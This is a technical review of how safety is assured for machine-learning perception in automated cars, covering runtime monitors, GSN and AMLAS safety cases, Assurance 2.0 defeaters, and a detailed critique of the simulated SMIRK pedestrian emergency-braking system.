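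SafeML compares a batch of recent inputs with the training data. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023) converts the statistical distance between the two into an uncertainty between 0 and 1, using a curve fitted to artificially corrupted GTSRB images. In a synthetic driving example, the method needed about 140 samples for a reliable answer. At 30 images a second, collecting them takes 4.7 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 65 m. This is fast enough to detect that fog has set in, but a single strange sign would hardly change the result for the batch.

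Detecting unfamiliar input is not a reliable way to detect wrong output. A network may correctly read a sign with an unusual frame, yet report a person on an advertising poster as a pedestrian because the picture resembles pedestrians in its training data. The simulated emergency-braking system SMIRK discards unfamiliar detections, which prevents some needless braking but can also remove a real pedestrian.

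Developers can measure how often a detector of unfamiliar input raises false alarms within the ODD, but not what share of unfamiliar input it catches, because they have no representative sample of everything outside the ODD. Kläs and colleagues therefore recommend these detectors as a last line of defence but consider it questionable to include them in a numerical argument. They do include the GPS check for whether a car has left the country, because developers can estimate how often that happens and how reliably GPS detects it.

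### Monitors that check formal rules

A runtime monitor can check whether perception outputs make sense over time. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, write such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on changing values. One of their examples is:

G((distance < 30 m and object is a pedestrian) ⇒ F[0, 0.1 s](confidence > 0.8))

G means "always" and F means "at some point within the interval". The rule therefore says that whenever the detector reports a pedestrian closer than 30 m, its confidence must exceed 0.8 within a tenth of a second. Software translates the rule into a small program that runs alongside the detector.

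Yang and Wang tested a similar rule with a YOLOv4 pedestrian detector in simulation. The rule required a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while a pedestrian was within 30 m ahead. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. In one failure, glare from a low sun caused the detector to lose a tracked pedestrian for 12 frames.

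The monitor missed two cases in which the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled a statue. That works in a simulator, which records what each object really is, but a car on the road has no such record. A rule about reported pedestrians also can't catch a pedestrian the detector never reports.

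The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 3.6% on the false-alarm rate per scenario. If each scenario lasted a minute, a rate of 3.6% would mean about two false alarms an hour, which is too many if each one triggered emergency braking.

### Cross-checks with maps, radar and lidar

Other sources of information can reveal errors that can't be detected from the camera's output alone. If the map shows a stop sign at the next junction and the camera detects none, the mismatch is a reason to slow down. If lidar measures an upright object at the kerb where the detector returned no box, the planner can treat it as a possible pedestrian.

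A disagreement between the camera and the map does not show which one is wrong. If the camera detects an 80 sign and the map lists 50, the map may be out of date or the camera may have read a sign for another lane. Driving at 50 is the cautious choice, but a sudden drop in speed can surprise the driver behind. The check also fails when both sources are wrong in the same way, for example when the camera misses a temporary 50 sign at roadworks and the map still lists 80.

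Lidar measures shape and distance but can't normally read the number on a sign. Its pulses also reflect off spray and exhaust fumes, which can look like obstacles. Radar works in darkness and most fog, but pedestrians reflect its signal weakly, and metal objects such as drain covers can cause false alarms. Requiring two sensors to agree before the car brakes reduces false alarms, but the car may then fail to brake if either sensor misses a real obstacle. Cross-checks also help less when the same cause can make both sensors fail, as the calculations for redundant networks showed.

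### What the vehicle can do after a warning

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes two basic ways to use an uncertainty estimate. The software can replace an uncertain value with a safe default, or it can choose a value with enough margin.

Suppose the estimated probabilities for a speed limit are 97% for 80, 2.5% for 50 and 0.5% for 30, and the planner accepts a 1% risk of driving above the limit. The reading of 80 has a 3% risk of being too high, so the first method rejects it and uses the default, say 30. The second method chooses 50, because the probability of a lower limit is only 0.5%. This lets the vehicle drive faster than the default would, but it requires a reliable probability for every possible limit.

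The acceptable uncertainty can also depend on the situation. An error usually does less harm at walking pace than at 50 km/h, so the car could tolerate more uncertainty when moving slowly. However, Groß, Adler and colleagues point out that under ISO 26262, developers must not divide situations so finely that each one appears to need less protection.

**Slowing down** is often the easiest response to an alarm. At 30 km/h instead of 50, a sign legible from 50 m stays in view for 6 seconds instead of 3.6, and the distance for firm braking falls from 24 m to 9 m. Frequent false alarms would still make the car unpleasant to use and could cause rear-end collisions. At 10 images a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per image means one false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Waiting for five alarms in a row before slowing removes many of these, but takes about half a second, or 7 m at 50 km/h.

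When a perception output is unreliable, the car can switch to a simpler system that uses another sensor and that engineers can verify more easily. Switching only helps if the backup can do the same job. A radar system can keep a safe distance from the car ahead, but it cannot replace a camera system that has stopped recognising speed limits.

**Handing over to the user** is an option at Level 3 but not at Level 4. If the user needs ten seconds to take over, a car at 50 km/h travels 139 m in that time, so a handover is suitable for thickening fog but too slow for an uncertain detection of a stop sign 50 m ahead. Repeated false requests may also lead users to take later ones less seriously.

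When a warning indicates that perception may be unreliable, the car can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is a controlled stop in the safest available place. Stopping can itself be dangerous, because a stationary car in a motorway lane is an obstacle, so a false alarm can create an unnecessary hazard. The car also has to perceive its surroundings until it has stopped. If the warning concerns the camera, the manoeuvre needs other sensors or a path that the car identified as clear before the camera became unreliable.

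## How a safety argument is assembled

A developer with test results, data records and a runtime monitor still has to explain why these justify considering a component acceptably safe. Many standards require this explanation, called a safety case. To build it, the developer breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until a piece of evidence can support each of them.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Many authors draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six elements:

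- A goal is a claim that can be true or false, such as "the component recognises stop signs in rain".
- A strategy explains how narrower goals together support a broader one.
- A solution refers to a piece of evidence, such as a test report.
- A context defines a term or limits a claim, for example by referring to the description of the ODD.
- An assumption is a statement that the authors deliberately leave without support.
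- A justification gives the reason for a choice, for example that a standard permits the approach.

Arrows connect each goal to whatever supports it, and no goal may support itself, even indirectly. A context or an assumption applies to the whole argument beneath it, while a justification applies only to the element it is attached to. A hollow diamond marks a goal that is not yet developed.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club points out that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. A diagram can follow every GSN rule and still use a test on daytime images as evidence for a claim about night driving.

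### An argument for stop signs

Suppose the top goal is "the component recognises stop signs well enough in this ODD". One context refers to the ODD description. Another defines "well enough" by the earlier illustrative requirement, which allows one failure in a million encounters. An assumption covers the brakes, which other engineers assess. The strategy is to argue separately about the requirement, the test results, the test conditions and the limits of the ODD.

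| Supporting goal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The requirement is strict enough | Hazard analysis, accident statistics, braking calculations |
| The component meets the requirement in tests | Results on verification data, counted per physical sign, with an upper confidence bound |
| The tests resemble driving in the ODD | Comparison with weather and road records, photographs of the same signs in real and artificial rain |
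| The car detects when it leaves the ODD and responds safely | Tests of the position check, the rain sensor and the car's response |

The top goal holds only if all four claims are true. A perfect test score supports only the second, and is of little use if the third is false.

The second goal is also the hardest to support, because it takes about three million encounters without a failure. If the developers cannot collect that many, they can change the argument. Suppose a map shows 99 of every 100 stop signs that the camera misses. The component can then be allowed to miss one sign in 10,000. Supporting that rate takes 30,000 encounters without a failure, or 15,000 hours of driving at two stop signs an hour. The developers must also add a goal to the diagram stating that the map lists the particular signs the camera tends to miss.

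### Dividing the argument by causes or by stages

*Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* divides the argument by causes of error. Its top goal is that the remaining risk from functional insufficiencies in the object detector is acceptable. Five goals support it:

- The training data reflect the environment.
- The detector still works when the environment changes.
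- It behaves consistently in critical situations.
- It tolerates differences between the training computer and the car.
- It tolerates changes to the vehicle, such as a new lens or camera height.

This argument is incomplete if its list of causes leaves one out. AMLAS, the University of York's method, follows the stages of development instead, which makes a skipped step easier to notice, although a team can still complete every stage and overlook a cause.

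| Stage | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Vehicle-level safety requirements, descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Requirements | Safety requirements for the component | Measurable requirements for the model, results of checking them |
| 3. Data | Requirements for the model | Data requirements, three data sets, a log of how the team made them, validation results |
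| 4. Learning | Requirements for the model, development data, internal test data | A trained model, a log of design decisions, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements, verification data | Verification results, reasons why the data are suitable |
| 6. Deployment | The verified model, descriptions of the system, environment and computer | A list of deployment assumptions, checks of the computer, integration test results |

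Each stage also comes with a GSN template. Developers fill in the details of their own component, and the completed templates together form its safety case. Researchers have done this for SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins et al., 2025) works through the stages with a stop-sign detector and illustrative numbers. The scoping stage sets three requirements for the detector. It must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames in which the sign is within 80 m, report a nonexistent stop sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 m of their true position. The paper explicitly assumes that the vehicle-level analysis behind these requirements is correct.

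These limits are weak on their own. Because the 95% requirement applies per frame, it allows a detector to miss one sign in 20 throughout the approach. At 30 frames a second, a false-report rate just under 1% means almost 18 false reports a minute. The software that combines the frames has to remove most of these errors, so the safety case also needs evidence that it does.

In the requirements stage, Paterson and colleagues replace all three limits with one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A detector that should fail can meet this requirement. For example, a detector that finds 90% of the signs without a false report, but cannot find the rest at any threshold, has an average precision of 0.90 yet misses twice as many signs as the original limit allows. AMLAS requires developers to show that the new requirement preserves the old ones, which should catch the problem.

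The detector must reach 0.90 across different levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and sign damage. The levels in the example make 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every one that can occur. The example uses German images for a British car, so the team removes signs that do not exist in Britain and adds synthetic images of heavy rain. The images come from a different camera, which the team accepts because it has the same resolution and comparable performance. A real safety case would need a test to support that judgement.

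In the learning stage, the team starts from a network already trained for an automated lorry and trains many candidates. It then picks one that passes the internal test and has a good balance between missed signs and false reports.

Verification must be independent of development. The verification data deliberately include many difficult but realistic cases, so the error rate on them does not estimate the rate on the road. In the example, testers also thicken artificial fog until average precision falls below 0.90. The detector passes if this happens only in fog thicker than the car will meet. The argument then needs a further goal, that artificial fog affects the detector as real fog does. This is doubtful because Agnihotri and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two effects.

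The car's computer stores the network's weights less precisely than the training computer does, so the team repeats the verification tests on the car's computer. After deployment, developers monitor the component's performance and watch for changes that could make the requirements outdated. Burton argues in *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* that this monitoring is necessary because an assurance argument can never be perfect at design time.

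### How much each kind of evidence contributes

A GSN diagram shows which evidence supports a goal but not how strongly. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (2019), state what has to be true for a measurement to support a performance claim:

measured result > target ⇒ probability that the component meets its guarantee > required probability

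The step from left to right needs its own argument, which Burton and colleagues divide into four claims. They use these claims to assess two common kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Tests on a data set | Analysis of small image changes |
|---|---|---|
| The method can reveal the relevant faults | It measures overall performance but can miss systematic faults and poor robustness | It looks only for errors caused by the changes it models |
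| The measurement is relevant to real performance | Failures show real weaknesses, but recording conditions may differ from those in the car | The connection is unclear |
| The sample is representative | It probably shares the biases of the training data and may lack rare cases | The search around each image is exhaustive, but the result depends on which images the testers choose |
| The results extend to all inputs | The size and make-up of the data set limit this | No clear method exists |

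They conclude that existing methods provide evidence "of only limited value" for a safety case, and suggest that a combination may be convincing. The table records their judgement and does not measure how much either method contributes.

An experiment by Burton and colleagues illustrates the first claim. They trained a network to detect pedestrians and looked for parts of it that respond to the lower body. In 383 street images from Munich, these parts were active for 80% to 85% of pedestrians. After the researchers masked the lower half of each person, the figure fell to between 5% and 25%. Counting missed pedestrians would not have revealed that these parts depend on the lower body being visible.

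The drop is unsurprising, because the researchers had selected these parts for their response to the lower body. They do not report how many more pedestrians the detector missed, and in their example image it still finds a woman whose lower half they masked. The result is a good reason to test the detector on pedestrians behind parked cars and pushchairs, but it does not show that the detector fails on them.

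### Signs that look alike

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which signs a classifier confuses. With GTSRB's 43 classes, there are 43 × 42 = 1,806 ways to mistake one sign for another. Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg, in *On Safety Assurance Case for Deep Learning Based Image Classification*, argue that a safety case for traffic-sign classification must address errors caused by similar classes. They use the similarity of the signs to rate how vulnerable the classifier is to each confusion, then combine this rating with the severity of the consequences. Higher-risk confusions need more convincing evidence.

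Speed-limit signs for 30 and 80 look alike in a blurred image, and reading 30 as 80 makes the car drive much too fast. The safety case could have a separate goal for this error, with its own tests and confidence bound. The overall test results might be enough for confusion between two similar animal warning signs.

How similar two signs look to a person does not reliably predict whether a network will confuse them, as the GTSRB committee's errors on the overexposed diamond showed. Developers should therefore also base the ratings on the errors they observe in tests.

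### Assurance 2.0 and defeaters

Most safety cases collect reasons to believe a claim. Assurance 2.0, a framework that Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose, also requires authors to search for defeaters, which are reasons why the claim might be false or the argument for it inadequate. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists three types, which could affect the stop-sign argument as follows:

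- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, recordings may show that the component misses stop signs covered in snow.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The people who labelled the test images may have overlooked the same signs as the component.
- An undercutting defeater is a gap between evidence and claim. A perfect score on daytime images does not show that the component works at night.

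Bloomfield and Rushby use "undercutting" for both of the last two. Whoever writes the case must show that a defeater is mistaken, or change the system or the argument until it no longer applies. They could answer the defeater about night driving by testing at night or by restricting the ODD to daytime. If some doubt remains, they must record it and consciously accept it. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a defeater that raises an open doubt and survives investigation leaves the claim "unsupported" but doesn't show that it is false.

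Assurance 2.0 also calls for deductive steps, in which the supporting claims guarantee the claim above them. Successful tests in rain, fog and darkness guarantee success throughout the ODD only if no other condition matters. Whoever writes the argument has to add this assumption as a separate claim, called a side claim, and find evidence for it. If there is no evidence, the side claim still makes the gap visible.

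Evidence must also distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend compares the probability of seeing evidence e if the claim c is true with its probability if c is false:

weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

A weight near 1 means strong support, and a weight near 0 means almost none. Suppose a classifier reads all 421 signs in a test correctly, and the claim is that its error rate is one in a million. The weight is 0.97 if the alternative is an error rate of one in 100, but only 0.002 if the alternative is one in 100,000. The perfect score is therefore strong evidence against a poor classifier, but it does almost nothing to show that the error rate is one in a million. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer ratings such as low, medium and high to calculated weights, because the probabilities are hard to estimate.

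### Confirmation bias

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may look for evidence in its favour and read ambiguous results generously. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) reports a related criticism from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson that GSN concentrates on the structure of an argument and offers little guidance on judging the evidence. Developers sometimes use GSN only to document decisions they have already made.

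Chen and colleagues reply that this applies to other notations too, and that the method behind the diagram matters more. The Safety-Critical Systems Club recommends that reviewers challenge the argument while the authors write it. Bloomfield and Rushby consider outside review a good defence, but note that it usually comes late. They propose that a separate team write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. This is easier than arguing that the system is safe, because one strong defeater is enough.

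These replies are plausible, but Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet evaluated countercases when they proposed them. Authors can also fill a list with defeaters that are easy to answer. One method scores an argument by the number of resolved defeaters, so 19 out of 20 scores higher than 4 out of 5. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the method does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. If the one open defeater is that the tests contain no night images, resolving the other 19 adds little confidence.

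### Whether weak evidence adds up

Doubts about individual claims accumulate in a large safety case, even though its size can make it look convincing. If the top goal depends on 20 independent claims and the authors are 95% confident in each, they can be only 36% confident (0.95²⁰) that all 20 are true. At 99% each, the figure is 82%. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply confidences this way for deductive arguments and warn that the weakest claim matters most. Extra evidence for claims that are already well supported therefore adds little confidence in the top goal.

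Several pieces of evidence for the same claim can add up, but only if they are independent. If each of ten independent results is twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the ten together are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely when it is true. If all ten depend on the same faulty labels, they may provide little more evidence than one. An accuracy test, a stress test and a calibration test on GTSRB all have the same gap, since none of them includes a real image taken at night.

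Nobody has a reliable general formula for combining such evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review by Graydon and Holloway of 12 proposed methods, all of which could produce implausible results. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls the calculation of confidence "very much a research topic". According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby later argued that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. A reader of a safety case should therefore look for the necessary claim with the least support before considering any overall score.

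### When one network does all the driving

The argument for stop signs assumes that the component outputs what it has recognised. In an end-to-end system, one network turns sensor data directly into driving commands and may not produce a list of signs and pedestrians to test. Without one, developers can measure how often the car fails to stop at a stop sign, but not how often the network fails to recognise it.

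The car's behaviour is closer to the hazard than a missing bounding box is, so testers who assess behaviour don't have to work out which missed detections matter. But the requirements become broader, such as "avoid collisions with other vehicles", and *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* warns that this makes measurable criteria much harder to define.

End-to-end systems also need different tests. Testers can run a sign detector on recorded images and compare its output with labels. A recorded drive cannot fully test an end-to-end system, because the later images depend on how the original driver braked and steered, so testers need a simulator or a real car. A correct stop doesn't show whether the car recognised the sign or followed the car in front. Testers could repeat the scene in simulation without the sign, and if the car still stops, something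 else caused it to.

Developers could train the network to report signs as an additional output, but a correct report would not prove that the driving depends on it. The network might report a stop sign and not stop the car. A runtime monitor can compare the planned speed with a map that lists a stop sign, but it has no recognised sign to check.

Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the company Wayve, apply Assurance 2.0 to Wayve's end-to-end system. They divide the argument into requirements, testing and operation, then into 15 stages of work. For each stage they consider the people, tools, methods, materials and organisation, and how to assess each of these, which produces at least 150 smaller arguments. The published parts rely on evidence such as requirement reviews, data set quality scores, audits of monitoring procedures, and test managers' CVs.

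This structure helps a company find missing work, and it does not need a separate perception output. But most of the evidence concerns how people develop the system, and the paper reports no driving performance. A qualified team with audited procedures could still produce a network that fails to respond to stop signs at night, so this evidence does little to distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their qualitative measures are insufficient for complex evidence and call for quantitative ones.

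## A complete safety case: pedestrian emergency braking in simulation

The published parts of Wayve's safety case contain no driving results, so outsiders cannot check whether the results support its argument. They can check this for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) follows AMLAS from the hazards to the final tests and provides the requirements, data, software and results. In *SMIRK*, Socha, Borg and Henriksson (2022) offer the system to other researchers for work on testing and requirements.

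Borg and colleagues' tables do not fully support their conclusion that the evidence is sufficient within a very narrow ODD. One requirement has two different limits, and the system rejects one of the three test pedestrians too often.

### From radar signal to braking

SMIRK uses a radar and a forward-facing camera on a simulated Audi A4. It decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and the software calculates the time to collision, assuming that neither the car nor the object changes speed or direction. SMIRK continues only if this time is under four seconds.
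2. A YOLOv5 network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it finds one, an out-of-distribution detector checks whether the contents of the bounding box resemble the training images.
4. Simple rules check plausibility, for example that pedestrians do not fly.
5. If the detection passes every check, SMIRK brakes at full power.

The out-of-distribution detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into far fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs images like those in its training data more accurately than others, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar object. If the error exceeds a threshold, SMIRK rejects the detection and then ignores the object whatever later images show. SMIRK switches the check off at distances below 10 m, where the autoencoder could not reliably tell pedestrians from cylinders.

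The ODD is a single-lane country road between open fields, on a clear day with the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. SMIRK is a Level 1 system, so a driver monitors the road throughout.

### Two hazards and six numerical requirements

The project partners identified two hazards in a joint workshop. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian may die, but the partners rated controllability as high because the driver can still brake. Ghost braking, where SMIRK brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, can also be fatal, and the driver cannot prevent it.

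From these hazards they derived requirements for the pedestrian recognition component, which includes the out-of-distribution detector. For objects with a time to collision under four seconds, the component must:

- identify pedestrians within 80 m with an accuracy of 93%
- miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 m
- produce no more than 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m, or one in 1,000 images
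- miss a pedestrian within 80 m at most once in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images
- locate pedestrians within 80 m to within 50 cm
- process at least ten images a second

The component must also work for pedestrians of any size and appearance, in any upright pose. The requirements don't cover people sitting or lying on the road.

The 93% comes from an example in AMLAS, and Borg and colleagues adapted other limits from earlier research. They did not derive any of the limits from an accident rate. The safety case explicitly assumes that the component's safety requirements are correct, so meeting the limits would not show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

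### Pedestrians, shapes and separate data sets

The simulator's catalogue provided eight human figures, and each one appears in the same 616 scenarios, for a total of 4,928. In 560 of the 616, the figure crosses the road from the left or right at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the other 56, it moves along the road towards the car or away from it.

Five basic shapes represent objects for which SMIRK must not brake. Each crosses the road in 20 scenarios, for 100 in total, although an earlier version of *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* lists 200. The simulator recorded ten images a second and labelled the pedestrian's exact position in each.

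| Data set | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Borg and colleagues kept each pedestrian figure in a single set because the simulated images vary so little. Engineers from Infotiv, who had no part in developing the network, led the verification.

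The camera car stands still in every recording, although the requirements concern objects that the car is about to hit. The images therefore show a pedestrian at many positions, but not in the proportions that a moving car would record.

### Results on the verification data

The verification data contain 208,884 images. Borg and colleagues report results for the YOLOv5 detector alone and for the detector combined with the out-of-distribution detector:

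| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 cm. In the later system tests, the network took at most 51.6 milliseconds per image, about half the permitted time.

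On its own, the detector produced too many false positives. The out-of-distribution detector removed most of them, but it also discarded 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 m.

Some of the published figures need correcting, though none of the corrections changes a verdict. The percentages of pedestrians found and missed are shares of all images, including those without a pedestrian. Counting only images with a pedestrian raises the share found by both together from 94.4% to 98.0%, and the share missed from 3.2% to 3.4%. One table also gives 2,972 misses within 50 m where two others give 2,927. The lower number is right, because it is the only one that makes hits and misses add up to the same total with and without the out-of-distribution detector.

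### A requirement with two limits

The fourth row of the table has two limits because the paper is inconsistent. The written requirement is that 99% of five-image sequences contain at most one miss, so at most 1% may contain more, but the results tables use a limit of 3%. SMIRK had more than one miss in 2.3% of sequences, which is within the limit in the tables but does not meet the written requirement.

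The journal version, published in 2023, still requires 99% and still compares the results with 3%. The earlier version also required 99%, so the figure is not a typing error introduced in the journal version.

If the written requirement applies, neither configuration passes. The detector alone has too many false positives, and adding the out-of-distribution detector leaves too many sequences with repeated misses. Nothing suggests that the team relaxed the limit to pass, but an assessor would need a dated record of each limit, like the one Patel and Jung kept.

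SMIRK might meet both limits with a different threshold. Its false-positive rate is far below the permitted 0.1%, so the out-of-distribution detector could reject fewer detections. Developers would have to choose the new threshold without using the verification data.

### The construction worker

The misses are very unevenly distributed among the three figures. The table counts them at all distances.

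| Figure | Detector alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Most misses of the child occurred more than 80 m away, where the requirements do not apply. The construction worker, the only man in the verification data, accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 detections that the out-of-distribution detector wrongly discarded. His work clothes are the likely reason, since none of the three figures in the development data is a construction worker. The result is weak evidence of a difference between men and women in general, but it shows that the system can reject people because they look unlike the figures in the development data.

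The data contain about 29,000 images of the construction worker within 50 m, so the system missed him in about 9% of them. The limit of 7% applies to all pedestrians together, and the system met it with an average of 3.2%. But another requirement is that recognition must not depend on appearance, and Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they call the most troublesome group. The system would have failed the same check for the construction worker.

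His misses also came in clusters. If they had been spread randomly over his images, they would have produced about 1,900 sequences with two or more misses. The out-of-distribution detector raised the total for all figures from 201 to 3,499.

This is worse because rejection is permanent. If the autoencoder rejects the construction worker in the first image after the radar trigger, SMIRK will not brake for him at all. For a stationary pedestrian, the radar triggers within 50 m at car speeds up to 45 km/h. If 9% of those first images lead to rejection, SMIRK would fail to brake in about one in eleven such encounters.

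Three figures are also too few to support a claim about appearance in general. Even if they were a random sample of pedestrians and SMIRK had passed with all three, the upper 95% confidence bound on the share of appearances it fails on would be 63%.

The system is also weak at detecting partly visible pedestrians. The pedestrian detector alone missed 165 of 1,031 pedestrians at the edge of the image, or 16%, and adding the out-of-distribution detector raised the miss rate to 22%. The pedestrian detector's misses within 50 m also totalled 165, so these are probably the same misses. A person stepping into view close to the car is dangerous, but such cases have little effect on an average over 200,000 images.

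### What the simple shapes show

The false-positive rate of 0.21% per image understates how often the detector mistakes shapes for pedestrians, because nearly all the images show pedestrians. Only 1,000 of the 208,884 verification images come from scenarios with shapes. Subtracting the false positives for the three human figures from the total leaves 456 for these 1,000 images, so the detector alone mistook a shape for a pedestrian in 46% of them. In the internal test data, where the shapes were spheres and cones, the share was 69%.

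In use, SMIRK analyses a camera image only when the radar reports an object on a collision course. Ghost braking therefore depends on how often SMIRK mistakes such an object for a pedestrian, and the rate per image is a poor measure of this. Without the out-of-distribution detector, ghost braking would have been common even in this empty landscape.

The out-of-distribution detector rejected every sphere, cone, cube and pyramid. The remaining 23 false positives within 80 m were badly fitting boxes around real pedestrians, so braking would have been right. Borg and colleagues found that newcomers struggled to understand how a detected pedestrian could count as a false positive, and they recommend internal training on such metrics.

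Perfect results on four plain shapes are weak evidence of how the autoencoder would handle deer, road signs or bushes. A statue or scarecrow probably resembles a person much more closely than a cube does, so the autoencoder might accept it. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their examples of non-pedestrians are very limited, because the simulated scene contains only what they put there. They leave open how to specify such examples for simulated data.

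### Braking tests

A car can brake too late even if its detector passes tests on single images, so the project also tested the whole system. Varying the pedestrian's starting position, distance, appearance, speed and direction, and the car's speed, gave 2,430 combinations. The testers used a tool to choose 25 of these, meant to include every pair of values at least once. They chose 13 of 324 combinations for the shapes in the same way, then repeated all 38 tests with the values randomly changed by up to 10%.

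SMIRK started braking in every pedestrian test and never braked for a shape. In the 25 original tests, it braked at the first possible image after the radar trigger, but two still ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 15 m away, and the car slowed from 11 m/s to 3.1 m/s before impact. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 m/s.

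The second result needs an explanation. The car and pedestrian approached each other at 19 m/s, so they had about a second before impact. Even if the brakes took half a second to respond, full braking at 8 m/s² should have slowed the car by about 5 m/s. The radar may have triggered late. The test measures only the delay between the trigger and the start of braking, so it would not detect a late trigger.

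Both tests count as passed because SMIRK only had to start braking. *Will it stop?* (2026), a test-track study of production cars approaching a dummy vehicle, counts a run as successful only if the car stops before the target without help from the safety driver. By that criterion, SMIRK would have failed two of its 25 tests. Some collisions are physically unavoidable, but a safety case should then show that no system could have prevented them.

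The 25 tests also leave out some pairs of values, although Borg and colleagues describe the coverage as complete. Six appearances and five directions alone make 30 pairs, and each test covers one. Only one test, which ended at 15.99 m/s, has a pedestrian moving straight towards the car, so the tests never combine that direction with the other five appearances.

The recorded speeds differ from the planned speeds in about half the tests. For example, one test planned for 15 to 20 m/s has a recorded starting speed of 3.73 m/s. If the recorded speeds are right, the gaps in coverage may be even larger.

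The construction worker appeared in four of the 25 tests and again in their four altered versions, and SMIRK braked each time. This does not rule out the problem with his appearance, because with a 9% chance of rejection per encounter, eight successes in a row would still happen almost half the time.

### What the argument takes for granted

The safety case consists of 34 documents and other items, such as data sets and test results, linked by a GSN argument for each AMLAS stage. Two formal inspections covered the requirements and the data specification. Reviewers from the partner organisations first worked alone and then compared their findings, but the contradictory limits remained in the final paper. The arguments mostly cite the item that supports each claim, so a reader has to open the results to find out how strong the support is.

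RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains SMIRK, limits the safety case to the problems that machine learning introduces. It assumes that the rest of the development meets ISO 26262 and provides no assurance for external tools. It also forbids any use of the software in real vehicles.

The argument also relies on the driver. When the out-of-distribution detector rejects an object, SMIRK does not brake and leaves control with the driver, which the safety case describes as the safe response. This is reasonable when the object is a cube, but when it is a person, the driver has to react without help, and SMIRK has no display to warn them. The same design would be unsuitable for a Level 4 car.

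Because industrial partners were reluctant to attach their names to anything that might suggest liability, the project removed most records of who had contributed what. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this as a threat to validity. They still name the companies that led development and verification, but an assessor would have less evidence that verification was independent of development.

### From the simulator to a road

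SMIRK's reliance on simulation is common. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that developers usually test a model on separate data first, then test the whole system mainly in simulation, for safety and to save money. However, Borg and colleagues found in earlier work that very similar scenarios could give considerably different results in two simulators, and they recommend moving SMIRK to other simulators.

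The simulated radar is a particular weakness because it gives all pedestrians the same signature and all shapes another, simpler one. SMIRK runs its pedestrian detector on the camera image only after a radar trigger, so it might miss a real pedestrian who reflects radar weakly. Borg and colleagues concede that more realistic signatures could have changed the results.

A comparison with a real car would reduce some of this uncertainty. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) reports that braking in its simulator closely matched that of a 2015 Lincoln MKZ on a test track. Borg and colleagues report no such comparison for SMIRK. Such a comparison would help to explain the collision at 15.99 m/s, but it would not show whether a network trained on simulated pedestrians recognises real people.

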